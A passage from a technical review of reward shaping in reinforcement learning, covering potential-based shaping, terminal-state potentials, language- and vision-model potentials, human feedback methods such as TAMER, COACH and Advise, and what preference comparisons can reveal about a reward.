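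Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. With Φ = V*, the best actions get a shaped reward of 0 and all others get less. But if all values start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, this threshold is 0.05, so even the best action falls short and the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.05, so a slightly bad action can look like an improvement and the agent keeps repeating it.

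On a grid of 25 by 25 squares, learners that started from −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps, although they had the perfect potential. Starting from 0 gave fast but initially unsteady progress. The best starting value was very close to zero. (The paper prints it as 0.01, but the argument calls for a value slightly below zero, so a minus sign seems to be missing.)

To fix this, they add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, choosing it so that each ordinary move earns an extra reward b. This does not change which states the potential favours. In a grid task with a reward of 1 at the goal, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched the starting values.

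The shift also changes the reward for ending an episode, by b/(1 − γ). In a second version of the task, each step gave a reward of −1. For learners that started from 0, the matching shift was b = 1, which at γ = 0.95 adds 20 to the reward for ending. Some runs then learned very quickly, but others got stuck returning to the square where the step limit had ended an earlier episode. In two standard control tasks with neural networks, a suitable shift helped, but a wrong one did much harm. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, every positive b brought performance close to zero.

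Shaping can also discourage the agent from taking a correct step when that step raises the potential only slightly. Staying in a state with a positive potential earns a shaping reward of −(1 − γ)Φ(s) per step, and a small rise in potential may not be enough to offset it. With γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = 0.5, a step that raises the potential by less than about 0.056 earns a negative shaping reward, although the sum over the episode still cancels. Müller and Kudenko used potentials that grow exponentially to reduce this effect.

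### Final states need a potential of zero

Over T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends in a state whose potential is not zero, the first term remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when to stop.

Add a second exit to the small world. The move from B to a new final state H pays 0, so G is still the right exit. Let Φ(B) = 0.5, Φ(G) = 0 and Φ(H) = 2. The shaped rewards are

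B→G: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5
B→H: 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3.

The agent now prefers the wrong exit, as it does whenever Φ(H) is above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. With Φ(H) = 0, leaving through H earns −0.5 and the right exit again earns more, by the original margin of 1.

This example is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which treats a final state as one where the agent stays forever. In H the agent would then receive 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 at every further step. With discounting, these rewards total −2 from H, or −1.8 from B, which lowers the 1.3 to the correct −0.5. A program that stops the episode at H leaves them out.

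Grześ (2017) proposed setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains. This includes episodes cut off by a time limit, which are very common in practice, and Müller and Kudenko apply the rule to them too. The rule is right for a learner that treats the cut-off as the end of the task. Some learners instead add their own estimate of the reward that would have followed. They need to keep the potential at the cut-off, because otherwise V′ = V − Φ no longer holds at the last step.

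With this correction, if the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, every failed episode from the same start has the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* therefore argues that a final potential of zero is not always the best choice. A nonzero final potential keeps encouraging the agent to explore toward states with higher potential, but the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

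Setting the potential to zero when an episode ends can also act as a reward. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes an agent that has to fetch coffee without breaking a decoration. An automatic method sets the potential to −0.9 before the agent has the coffee and −1 afterwards. Breaking the decoration ends the episode and raises the potential to zero, so the agent earns 0.9 for breaking it without the coffee and 1.0 for breaking it with the coffee. The best policy is still to deliver the coffee, but the first accident reinforces breaking the decoration. *RECREG* (2026), a study of learning under safety rules, tried this kind of automated shaping in a grid world. It made learning slightly less stable, and the learner settled on a policy below the optimum. A second shaping method, based on cycles, led to the optimal policy.

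### Potentials that depend on actions, time or advice

A potential over states can express that B is a good place to be, but not that moving on from B is better than going back. Wiewiora, Cotton and Elkan (2003) therefore let it depend on actions too. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula as

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The terms cancel as before, but −Φ(s, a) remains, and this depends on the agent's choice. The shaped value of an action is Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

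In the original small world, finishing from B is worth 1 and going back is worth 0.81. Suppose the designer correctly favours finishing and gives it a potential of 0.3, with 0 for going back. Shaping subtracts these potentials, leaving values of 0.7 and 0.81, so an agent that takes the higher one goes back. If it adds the potentials back before choosing, it compares 1 with 0.81 and finishes.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the potential can also change during training, as long as the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one that was added when it entered. Suppose Φ(B) is 0.5 when the agent arrives and falls to 0.2 before it leaves. If the program subtracted only 0.2, the lap from A to B and back would give 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, and the agent could again gain reward by looping. Shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to choosing the agent's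 starting values, because those are set only once.

Human advice usually comes as plain bonuses with no potential behind them. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert it. The agent learns a second value function, with the advice as a negative reward, and uses it as a potential over states and actions:

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)].

It follows that γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice on average. An agent that compares the shaped values without correcting them is therefore maximising the original reward plus the advice, and the converse of the 1999 theorem shows that this can produce a policy that is not the best one for the original reward. For the guarantee to hold, the agent must again add Φ(s, a) back, and once its estimates are accurate the advice no longer affects what it does. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) discusses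 an alternative that removes the shaping reward for part of the training, which means a designer has to decide how long to keep it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lists further extensions, including potentials over an agent's beliefs when it cannot observe the full state.

### Potentials and rewards from vision and language models

Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged under these conditions, so its source does not have to be reliable. This makes vision and language models attractive sources, because they can roughly estimate progress in many tasks, even though they make mistakes.

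Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model score how close an agent is to its current subgoal, from 0 to 1, and use the score as the potential. They argue that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the scores are, and they check this in a world with three states. However, they leave out two conditions from the earlier extensions. In the numerical check, the final state keeps its potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy's return changes from 0.9 to 0.71, whereas setting the final state's potential to zero would have given −0.1. The optimal policy stays the same in this check, but the example with exit H shows that it can change.

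The other problem arises when the subgoal changes. Shaping adds the agent's score on the old subgoal, discounted by γ, and then subtracts its score on the new one. If the old score is 1 and the new score is 0, the terms do not cancel, and the agent keeps a bonus of 0.9 (at γ = 0.9) for finishing the subgoal. The paper's training run provides no evidence about speed either, because shaping was off. Scoring would have required about two calls to the language model per step, so the run left it out.

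The measurements come from *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026). Its method, VLM-PBRS, shows a small vision-language model two images of a simulated robot and asks which is closer to the goal. A Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into scores. The method rescales these scores to get the potential, which it sets to zero at final states. Because the potential changes as new answers arrive, the program recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored experience each time, to keep bonuses and penalties based on the same potential.

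They compared VLM-PBRS with the sparse reward alone and with RL-VLM-F, an existing method that uses the learned scores directly as rewards. For this comparison, they added the sparse reward to those scores. On five tasks, each with five runs per method, VLM-PBRS learned faster than the sparse reward alone. Using the scores directly worked about as well on two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, but interfered with learning on the other three.

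The labels were often poor. On the five tasks, the model's accuracy ranged from 55% to 75%, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same image. On two more tasks, the model was no better than chance, and VLM-PBRS did only slightly better than the sparse reward.

In a further test, a program replaced the vision-language model and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Clear gains began at 60% accuracy. Below 50%, learning tended to start more slowly than with the sparse reward, but the agent learned the task even when every label was wrong. The theorem implies that wrong labels don't change the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy within the training time. Müller and Kudenko report that even the runs with wrong labels eventually overtook the sparse-reward baseline, and suggest that the misleading potential at least made the agent explore more.

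Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) also show the difference between rewarding progress and rewarding a high level of progress in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o split robot tasks into subtasks and write a function that measures overall progress. With this function as the potential, agents reached nearly 100% success on two difficult tasks where the comparison methods stayed below 15%. When the raw progress value was the reward instead, the episode reward kept rising, but the success rate rose and then fell.

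A likely reason is that, when progress is the reward and γ = 0.99, an agent that stops at 90% progress and stays there collects 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 90. With progress as the potential, the same agent loses 0.009 per step. Wiewiora's equivalence proves only that the potential acts as a set of starting values, though Zhang and colleagues also present it as a proof that their method converges faster. Whether these values are better than zeros depends on the progress function, and the evidence that they are comes from the experiments.

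Other systems let the language model write the whole shaping reward as program code, without requiring a potential. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13 tasks. In one condition the model wrote the code once. In another it could revise the code up to three times after short training runs. These are the average success rates on five of the grid-world tasks, with ten runs each:

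| Task | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the larger DoorKey task, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, shaping raised the success rate from near zero to nearly 100%. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did better without shaping. Wang and colleagues call one frequent fault "reward flooding". In one DoorKey run, for example, the code gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, much like the bicycle of 1998, and solved the task about 5% of the time.

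The revisions helped, but it is less clear why. The prompt for the revised code also listed common faults, and the agent had up to 1,500 training episodes beyond the original 3,000. The extra episodes alone did not explain the gains in the grid worlds, but the list of faults explained a good part of them. With the list but no diagnosis of the particular run, success was 87.6% on the larger DoorKey task and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. When Wang and colleagues gave both conditions the same guidance and repeated the comparison with three language models on these two tasks, none of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

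## The 2000s and 2010s: people giving rewards by hand

A shaping reward can also come from a person who watches the agent and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". The person needs no programming skills and only has to recognise good behaviour, which can be easier than writing a formula for it. But the program receives each key press only as a number, such as 1 or −1, and the designer has to decide how the agent should use it.

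The first systems treated a person's feedback as a reward. Isbell and colleagues did this in 2001 with Cobot, a software agent that learned from the reactions of users in a text-based online world. Thomaz and Breazeal later had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen. At each step, the agent's reward was the sum of the task's reward and the trainer's signal. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that the two signals carry different information and that a program should keep them separate.

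### TAMER: predicting the trainer

Their alternative, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), ignores the task's own reward. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's signal for action a in state s. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agent calculates Ĥ for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.
2. The trainer presses a key or does nothing.
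3. If the trainer pressed a key, the program compares the signal with the prediction and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error. If not, it leaves Ĥ alone, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

The agent doesn't need random moves to explore. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps punishing it until the prediction for that action falls below the prediction for another.

In a fast task, the agent has already taken more actions by the time the trainer reacts. TAMER therefore divides each signal among recent actions, based on how likely it is that the trainer was reacting to each one. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed a reaction time anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the key press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit,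 the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

TAMER also ignores future signals, so its discount factor γ is effectively 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it. The agent then only has to learn which actions the trainer approves of.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. Sarsa(λ), which learned from the game's own reward, reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Other programs eventually did far better. One cleared more than 580,000 lines, but only after 3,000 games, and it had learned nothing in the first 500. For the first five episodes of Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better than a version of Sarsa(λ) tuned for performance over 20 episodes, but Sarsa(λ) then caught up. Human feedback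 gave the agents a fast start, but these experiments do not show that it led to better final policies.

### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone (2014) later noticed, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, that earlier systems had also discounted people's rewards unusually heavily. Cobot used a discount factor of γ = 0.7 and Thomaz and Breazeal used 0.75, while designers seldom go below 0.9 with programmed rewards. Knox and Stone traced this to human trainers' habit of giving more praise than blame.

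In Thomaz and Breazeal's study, 16 of 18 participants gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training, when the agent usually performed worst. In two TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even trainers whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more positive than negative reward.

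An agent that adds up this praise may find what Knox and Stone call a positive circuit, a loop that earns more praise than blame. If the loop earns enough, the agent stays in it and avoids the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the praise.

Suppose a trainer in the small world gives 1 for each correct move (A→B and B→G) and −0.5 for going back from B to A. From B, finishing is worth 1, but going back and forth forever is worth about 2.11 at γ = 0.9, so the agent never finishes. Adding the task's own reward of 1 for reaching G raises the value of finishing only to 2, so looping is still better.

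This trainer's signals add 1 to the return from B if the agent finishes and 2.11 if it loops. Potential-based shaping would add the same amount in both cases, so no potential could produce these signals. To remove the difference, the trainer would have to take back the praise for A→B, suitably discounted, whenever the agent returned to A. People who simply react to what they see are unlikely to do this.

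Heavier discounting makes the later praise worth less. If the trainer's signals are the only rewards, looping is worth about 0.39 at γ = 0.7, and the agent finishes. Looping becomes the best policy when γ rises above about 0.82. At γ = 0, the agent in B compares only the immediate rewards, 1 and −0.5.

Even with discounting this heavy, the 1999 theorem doesn't guarantee that the signal leaves the best policy unchanged. At γ = 0, a potential-based reward is −Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so a signal that helps the agent choose can't be potential-based. The agent does what the trainer approves of at each step, and the task's own reward matters only where it arrives immediately. This works if the trainer knows the right action in every state the agent visits, but the trainer has to micromanage.

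### Experiments on discounting and episodes

Knox and Stone first tested this explanation with the Mountain Car feedback of the 19 earlier trainers. They turned each trainer's feedback into a fixed reward function and had an agent learn to maximise it at discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1, for 4,000 episodes each. At γ = 1, the car never reached the goal within the 400-step limit during the last 500 episodes with any of the 19 reward functions. At γ = 0.99, the same was true of 18 of them. For every trainer, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted praise than the one with γ = 0.

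Those people had trained agents that ignored the future, and they might have reacted differently to agents that looked ahead. In the next experiment, people therefore trained forward-looking agents live. Trainers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The program, VI-TAMER, learned to predict the trainer's signal as before, but planned ahead to maximise the discounted sum of predicted signals. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

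Knox and Stone assigned ten people to each of five discount factors γ (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1) and got usable data from 42 of the 50. The robots did worse as γ increased. Significantly fewer reached the goal five times at γ = 0.9 or 1 than at γ = 0, while the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Of the 42 learned reward functions, 35 contained at least one positive circuit.

Some trainers seem to have noticed the problem. At γ = 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Yet half of all trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit. Giving only punishment would have removed the circuits and taught the robot to finish quickly. But in a task that can also end in failure, the same strategy may teach the agent to fail as soon as possible.

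Knox and Stone then had the robot return to the start and carry on after it reached the goal. The program counted rewards from later rounds in the value of reaching the goal. Among the 107 trainers in the analysis, success rates were similar for all discount factors below 1 and highest at γ = 0.99.

This fits the earlier point about constants, because a trainer who is generous overall in effect adds a constant to the reward for every move. If the task never ends, every policy collects that constant forever, so it no longer affects which policy is best. A loop that earns more praise than the correct route can still mislead the agent, because an endless task makes only the general level of praise harmless.

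Looking ahead also had benefits. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained robots from each of ten squares off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one robot at γ = 0.9 and one at γ = 1 found another way, and none did below 0.9. The robots with γ = 0.99 had apparently learned where the goal was as well as which moves the trainer liked.

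These results depended on a grid small enough for the program to update the value of every square many times per move. In another experiment at γ = 0.99, the program updated mainly the squares near the robot, as a learner in a large task has to do. The robot took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 when the program updated every square. Praise made familiar squares look more attractive than unexplored ones, which kept a value of 0.

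Limited planning helped in one case, when Knox and Stone added a pit that also ended the episode. More robots reached the goal ten times with limited planning than with full planning (p = 0.04, with about 15 trainers per group). Knox and Stone suspect that the full planner was better at finding positive circuits.

### Do people mean their feedback as an incentive?

A person who used praise as an incentive would need to make sure that the learner could not gain net reward by repeating a loop of actions, but a person who used it to say "that was right" would have no reason to. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) compared these two accounts in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* and concluded that people teach by communicating.

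*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), an earlier study by the same group, used a virtual animal-training task in which the accounts predict different feedback. People judged isolated actions in one experiment and taught a learner over time in the other. In both experiments, a model of feedback as comments on actions explained the results better than a model in which the teacher expects the learner to maximise reward.

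People also seem to read punishment as communication. In experiments reported in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), participants expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a message to work as well as a harmful one.

If feedback is a message, adding it to the task reward as if it were an incentive can change the optimal policy, as it does in the small world. But people might mean different things by their feedback. "Good" could mean "better than what you usually do" or "the right action here".

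### Feedback as a comment on current behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible while avoiding green ones. They first learned that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, the bad dog walked through the green squares, the alright dog took a safe detour, and the good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

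All participants thus rated the same first step of the detour, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for dogs that had been alright and −10.8 for dogs that had been good. On average, participants praised the step when it improved on bad behaviour and punished it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles the advantage of an action under the learner's current policy. This would also explain why trainers give less praise as the learner improves. In the original small world, finishing from B has an advantage of about 0.16 when the agent does so half the time and otherwise goes back. The advantage falls to 0 once the agent always finishes.

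The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the trainer's signal in place of the advantage in a policy-gradient update, so the program doesn't need to predict the trainer's signal or estimate any values.

TAMER can learn the wrong behaviour when a trainer's praise fades. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a TAMER robot many rapid rewards for staying still in front of a ball. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it learned to move forward, because the weaker signal lowered the predicted reward for staying. With COACH, any praise strengthens the action. A COACH robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three that did not require combining simpler behaviours or following a lure. One of the researchers did all the training, so the comparison is a demonstration and gives little evidence of how ordinary users would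 fare.

A designer could safely add this kind of signal to the task reward R if it were the exact advantage for a fixed policy, because the ranking of all policies would stay the same. Shaping R with a policy's own value function V as the potential turns it, on average, into that policy's advantage. For an optimal policy, the potential is V*. Adding the advantage to R therefore gives, on average, 2R + γV(s′) − V(s), which is double the task reward plus a potential-based shaping term. Neither the doubling nor the shaping changes how policies rank.

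In practice, V changes as the learner changes during training. The potential the agent gains on entering a state may therefore differ from the one it loses on leaving, which violates the previous section's condition for potentials that change over time. The difference shrinks as the policy stabilizes.

People's feedback is also not an exact advantage. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet the participants clearly punished it. The dog study is good evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour, but weaker evidence for this particular formula. (Later work reads people's comparisons in a related way, as judgements of regret.)

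Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave suboptimally with feedback in the form of rewards, judgements about the policy, or even advantages. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three types.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treated "right" and "wrong" as fallible labels for actions. Suppose a label is correct with probability C, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action. Considering only the labels for that action, the probability that it is optimal is

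C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 and two give about 0.94. With C = 0.5, the labels carry no information, so the probability is always 0.5.

Their method, Advise, also uses the task's own reward to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose there are two actions and a trainer mistakenly calls the worse one right. If the agent estimates from its own experience that this action has a 0.3 probability of being the best, the combined probability is about 0.63. Once experience has lowered that estimate to 0.01, the combined probability is about 0.04.

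Advise never adds the labels to the reward, so the task's optimal policy stays the same, and enough experience with the task reward can outweigh a limited number of wrong labels. This fails if the agent treats the labels as infallible (C = 1). A single "right" label then reduces the probability of every other action to zero, and experience can't raise those probabilities again.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, studied eight ways of combining human feedback with a task reward. Griffith and colleagues report that the two that worked most consistently used the feedback to influence the choice of actions and left the task reward unchanged. One of them, action biasing, adds the feedback to the estimated action values when the agent chooses an action and gradually reduces the feedback's weight. Once the weight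 reaches zero, only the task reward determines which policy is best.

Griffith and colleagues used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger to compare Advise with these methods and with adding the feedback to the reward. The table shows each method's gain in total reward compared with learning without feedback, over 300 episodes and as a share of the maximum possible reward.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Added to the reward |
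|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| After every action, always correct | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| After half the actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| After half the actions, 80% correct | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Advise did best in three of the four cases. Adding the feedback to the reward sometimes caused endless loops when the feedback was infrequent or wrong. In Frogger, Griffith and colleagues had to limit each signal to 1 to prevent these loops. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost approached.

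The feedback in these tests came from a program that knew the right action in each state, with random errors added in some conditions. Real trainers' errors may not be random. The participants with the bad dog tended to praise the detour, although it wasn't the shortest safe route. Advise would count that praise as evidence that the detour was optimal, and more of it would raise the probability Advise assigned to that wrong conclusion.

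## From 2017: rewards learned from comparisons, and what comparisons cannot reveal

A person who rewards an agent by hand has to watch the whole time it learns, and large neural networks may need thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge only a small sample of the agent's behaviour and trained a second network to predict their judgements.

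Their program shows a person two clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The program then fits a reward r̂ for each step, using the Bradley–Terry model with each clip's summed reward as its score.

They also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however much two clips differ in reward. The agent learns from r̂ while people keep comparing new clips of its latest behaviour.

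With 700 comparisons, agents performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Nobody had written a reward for backflips, but a one-legged robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Sometimes the learned reward worked better than the true one. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing, and this helped the agent learn. The learned reward thus contained a kind of shaping that nobody had designed, so the 1999 theorem did not guarantee that it left the best policy unchanged.

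As with scores for whole answers, comparisons cannot determine the zero point of r̂. The two clips in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant to every step changes both sums equally. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero for this reason. The constant does not matter if every episode has the same length, but if the agent can delay the end of an episode, it can make looping the best policy, as in the small world with states A, B and G.

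Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes for a different reason: an episode that ends when the robot falls over gives the agent information about the task that did not come from people. They replaced such endings with penalties that the agent had to learn about, which also made the constant harmless.

### When the data are sufficient

Skalse and colleagues studied what different kinds of data can determine about a reward. They group rewards into classes that would produce the same data, even in unlimited amounts, and separately into classes that give the same result for a particular use, such as finding an optimal policy. The data are sufficient for that use if rewards that would produce the same data always give the same result.

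Suppose the rewards for three outcomes could be (0, 1, 2), (5, 6, 7) or (0, 1, 10). Someone who always picks the better of two outcomes makes the same choices under all three sets of rewards. Someone who follows the Bradley–Terry model chooses randomly, with the same probabilities under the first two sets, but picks the third outcome more consistently under the last set. Both people's choices are enough to find the best outcome, but only the random choices are enough to determine whether the middle outcome is better than a gamble on the other two.

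Three kinds of change to a reward determine most of the classes.

Comparisons of full episodes cannot reveal potential shaping if all starting states have the same potential. Shaping changes the return of a full episode by −Φ(s₀), so every episode's return shifts by the same amount. If starting potentials differed, comparisons between episodes from different starts would reveal the shaping. Comparisons of fragments reveal it even when starting potentials are equal, because shaping adds γⁿΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the return of an n-step fragment from s to s′, and this amount depends on where the fragment begins and ends.

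S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action but keeps the average the same. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 for those states have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. It can also change the reward for a result the action can't produce to any value, because that reward doesn't affect the average.

An optimality-preserving transformation keeps the best actions in every state and can change almost everything else. To construct one, assign a new value Ψ(s) to each state, with 0 for final states. Then choose any new reward R₂ for which

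E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

holds for every action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The best actions then achieve the new value and all others fall short of it by any amount.

The table shows what each source leaves undetermined in a fixed environment. A move is "impossible" if the environment never makes it, and "unreachable" if no episode can include it.

| Source of data | Changes the data cannot detect | Always sufficient for an optimal policy? |
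|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full episodes | Shaping with equal potential at all starts; rewards for unreachable moves | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; rewards for impossible moves; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the single rewards and keeps zeros at zero | No |
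| Noiseless comparisons of full episodes | At least shaping with equal potential at all starts, multiplying by a positive number, and rewards for unreachable moves | No |
| Choices between lotteries over full episodes | Shaping with equal potential at all starts; multiplying by a positive number; rewards for unreachable moves | Yes |
| Optimal behaviour, with every best action shown in every state | All optimality-preserving transformations | Yes |

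These results assume unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the model describes. The results for noisy comparisons also assume that the noise level is known. If it is unknown, large rewards judged carelessly can produce the same pattern of choices as small rewards judged carefully, so the scale of the reward is undetermined too.

The result for noisy comparisons of fragments also depends on comparing fragments of different lengths. The proof compares a single move with an empty fragment, whose total reward is 0. If people prefer the move with probability P, its reward must be log(P/(1 − P)). Clips of equal length don't allow this comparison, so they cannot determine the constant.

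### Why one environment allows more changes

The last row of the table is consistent with the converse of the 1999 theorem, which showed that any shaping reward without a potential produces the wrong optimal policy for some environment and original reward. The converse applies to a designer who must choose F without knowing either. An optimality-preserving transformation is tailored to one environment, and constructing it requires knowing which actions are already optimal.

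For example, the bonus of 0.2 for moving from A to B in the small world does not come from a potential, but it did not change the optimal policy. With Ψ(B) = 1 and Ψ(A) = 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, going back from B is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, just below the 1 for finishing, so the condition holds. With a bonus of 0.25, Ψ(A) would be 1.15 and going back would be worth 1.035, which violates the condition.

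Potential shaping leaves every action's advantage unchanged. An optimality-preserving transformation only has to keep the best actions' advantage at zero and every other action's advantage below zero.

### Why noisy choices contain more information

Ordinal information is how outcomes rank from better to worse. Cardinal information also includes how much better one outcome is than another. An agent needs cardinal information when its actions have uncertain results.

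Suppose the agent can get the middle outcome for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. Under the rewards (0, 1, 2), the gamble is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the certain outcome is worth 1. Under (0, 1, 10), the gamble is worth 4. The best action differs even though both rewards rank the outcomes in the same order.

A person who never makes mistakes picks the best outcome over the middle one every time under both rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best outcome wins with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73 under the first reward and σ(9) ≈ 0.9999 under the second. Mistakes are rarer when the difference in reward is larger, so repeated comparisons show the size of the difference.

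Noiseless comparisons can sometimes yield cardinal information too. If people judge one large reward to be exactly as good as two small ones in a row, that judgment fixes the ratio of the large reward to the small one. Skalse and colleagues use such an environment to show that noiseless comparisons of fragments can, in some cases, determine everything about the reward except its scale.

In practice, noisy choices are an unreliable way to learn how much better one outcome is than another. At a difference of 9, people would choose the worse outcome about once in 8,100 comparisons, so a realistic data set would contain no such mistake and could not distinguish a difference of 9 from one of 12. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of choices are random, which makes large differences even harder to tell apart. Under that assumption, people would choose the better option 94.4% of the time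 at a difference of 5 and 95.0% at a difference of 9.

People's mistakes also have to follow the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Suppose people choose the better option 80% of the time, however much better it is. If each pair of the three outcomes appears equally often, the best-fitting adjacent scores are about 0.97 apart, whether the true rewards are (0, 1, 2) or (0, 1, 10). The scores would appear to show how much better one outcome is than another, but their spacing would come from the model rather than the true rewards.

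Skalse and colleagues suggest choices between lotteries as another source of cardinal information. A person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble, as in the example. These choices provide cardinal information even if people make no mistakes, though people would have to judge probabilities well.

### Rewards that fail in a changed environment

A reward that gives the right policy in the training environment may give the wrong one elsewhere. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and its true reward is 1 either way. Another reward assigns −12.75 to the first state and 14.75 to the second. Its average is also 1, so the action has the same value under both rewards.

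Now let the environment change so that the first result occurs 90% of the time. The true reward still averages 1, but the alternative now averages

0.9 × (−12.75) + 0.1 × 14.75 = −10.

Any target would work as well as −10, because the two averages give two equations for two unknown rewards, and these have a solution as long as the probabilities have changed. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that, wherever the probabilities differ, a reward equivalent to the true one under S′-redistribution in the first environment can have any average in the second.

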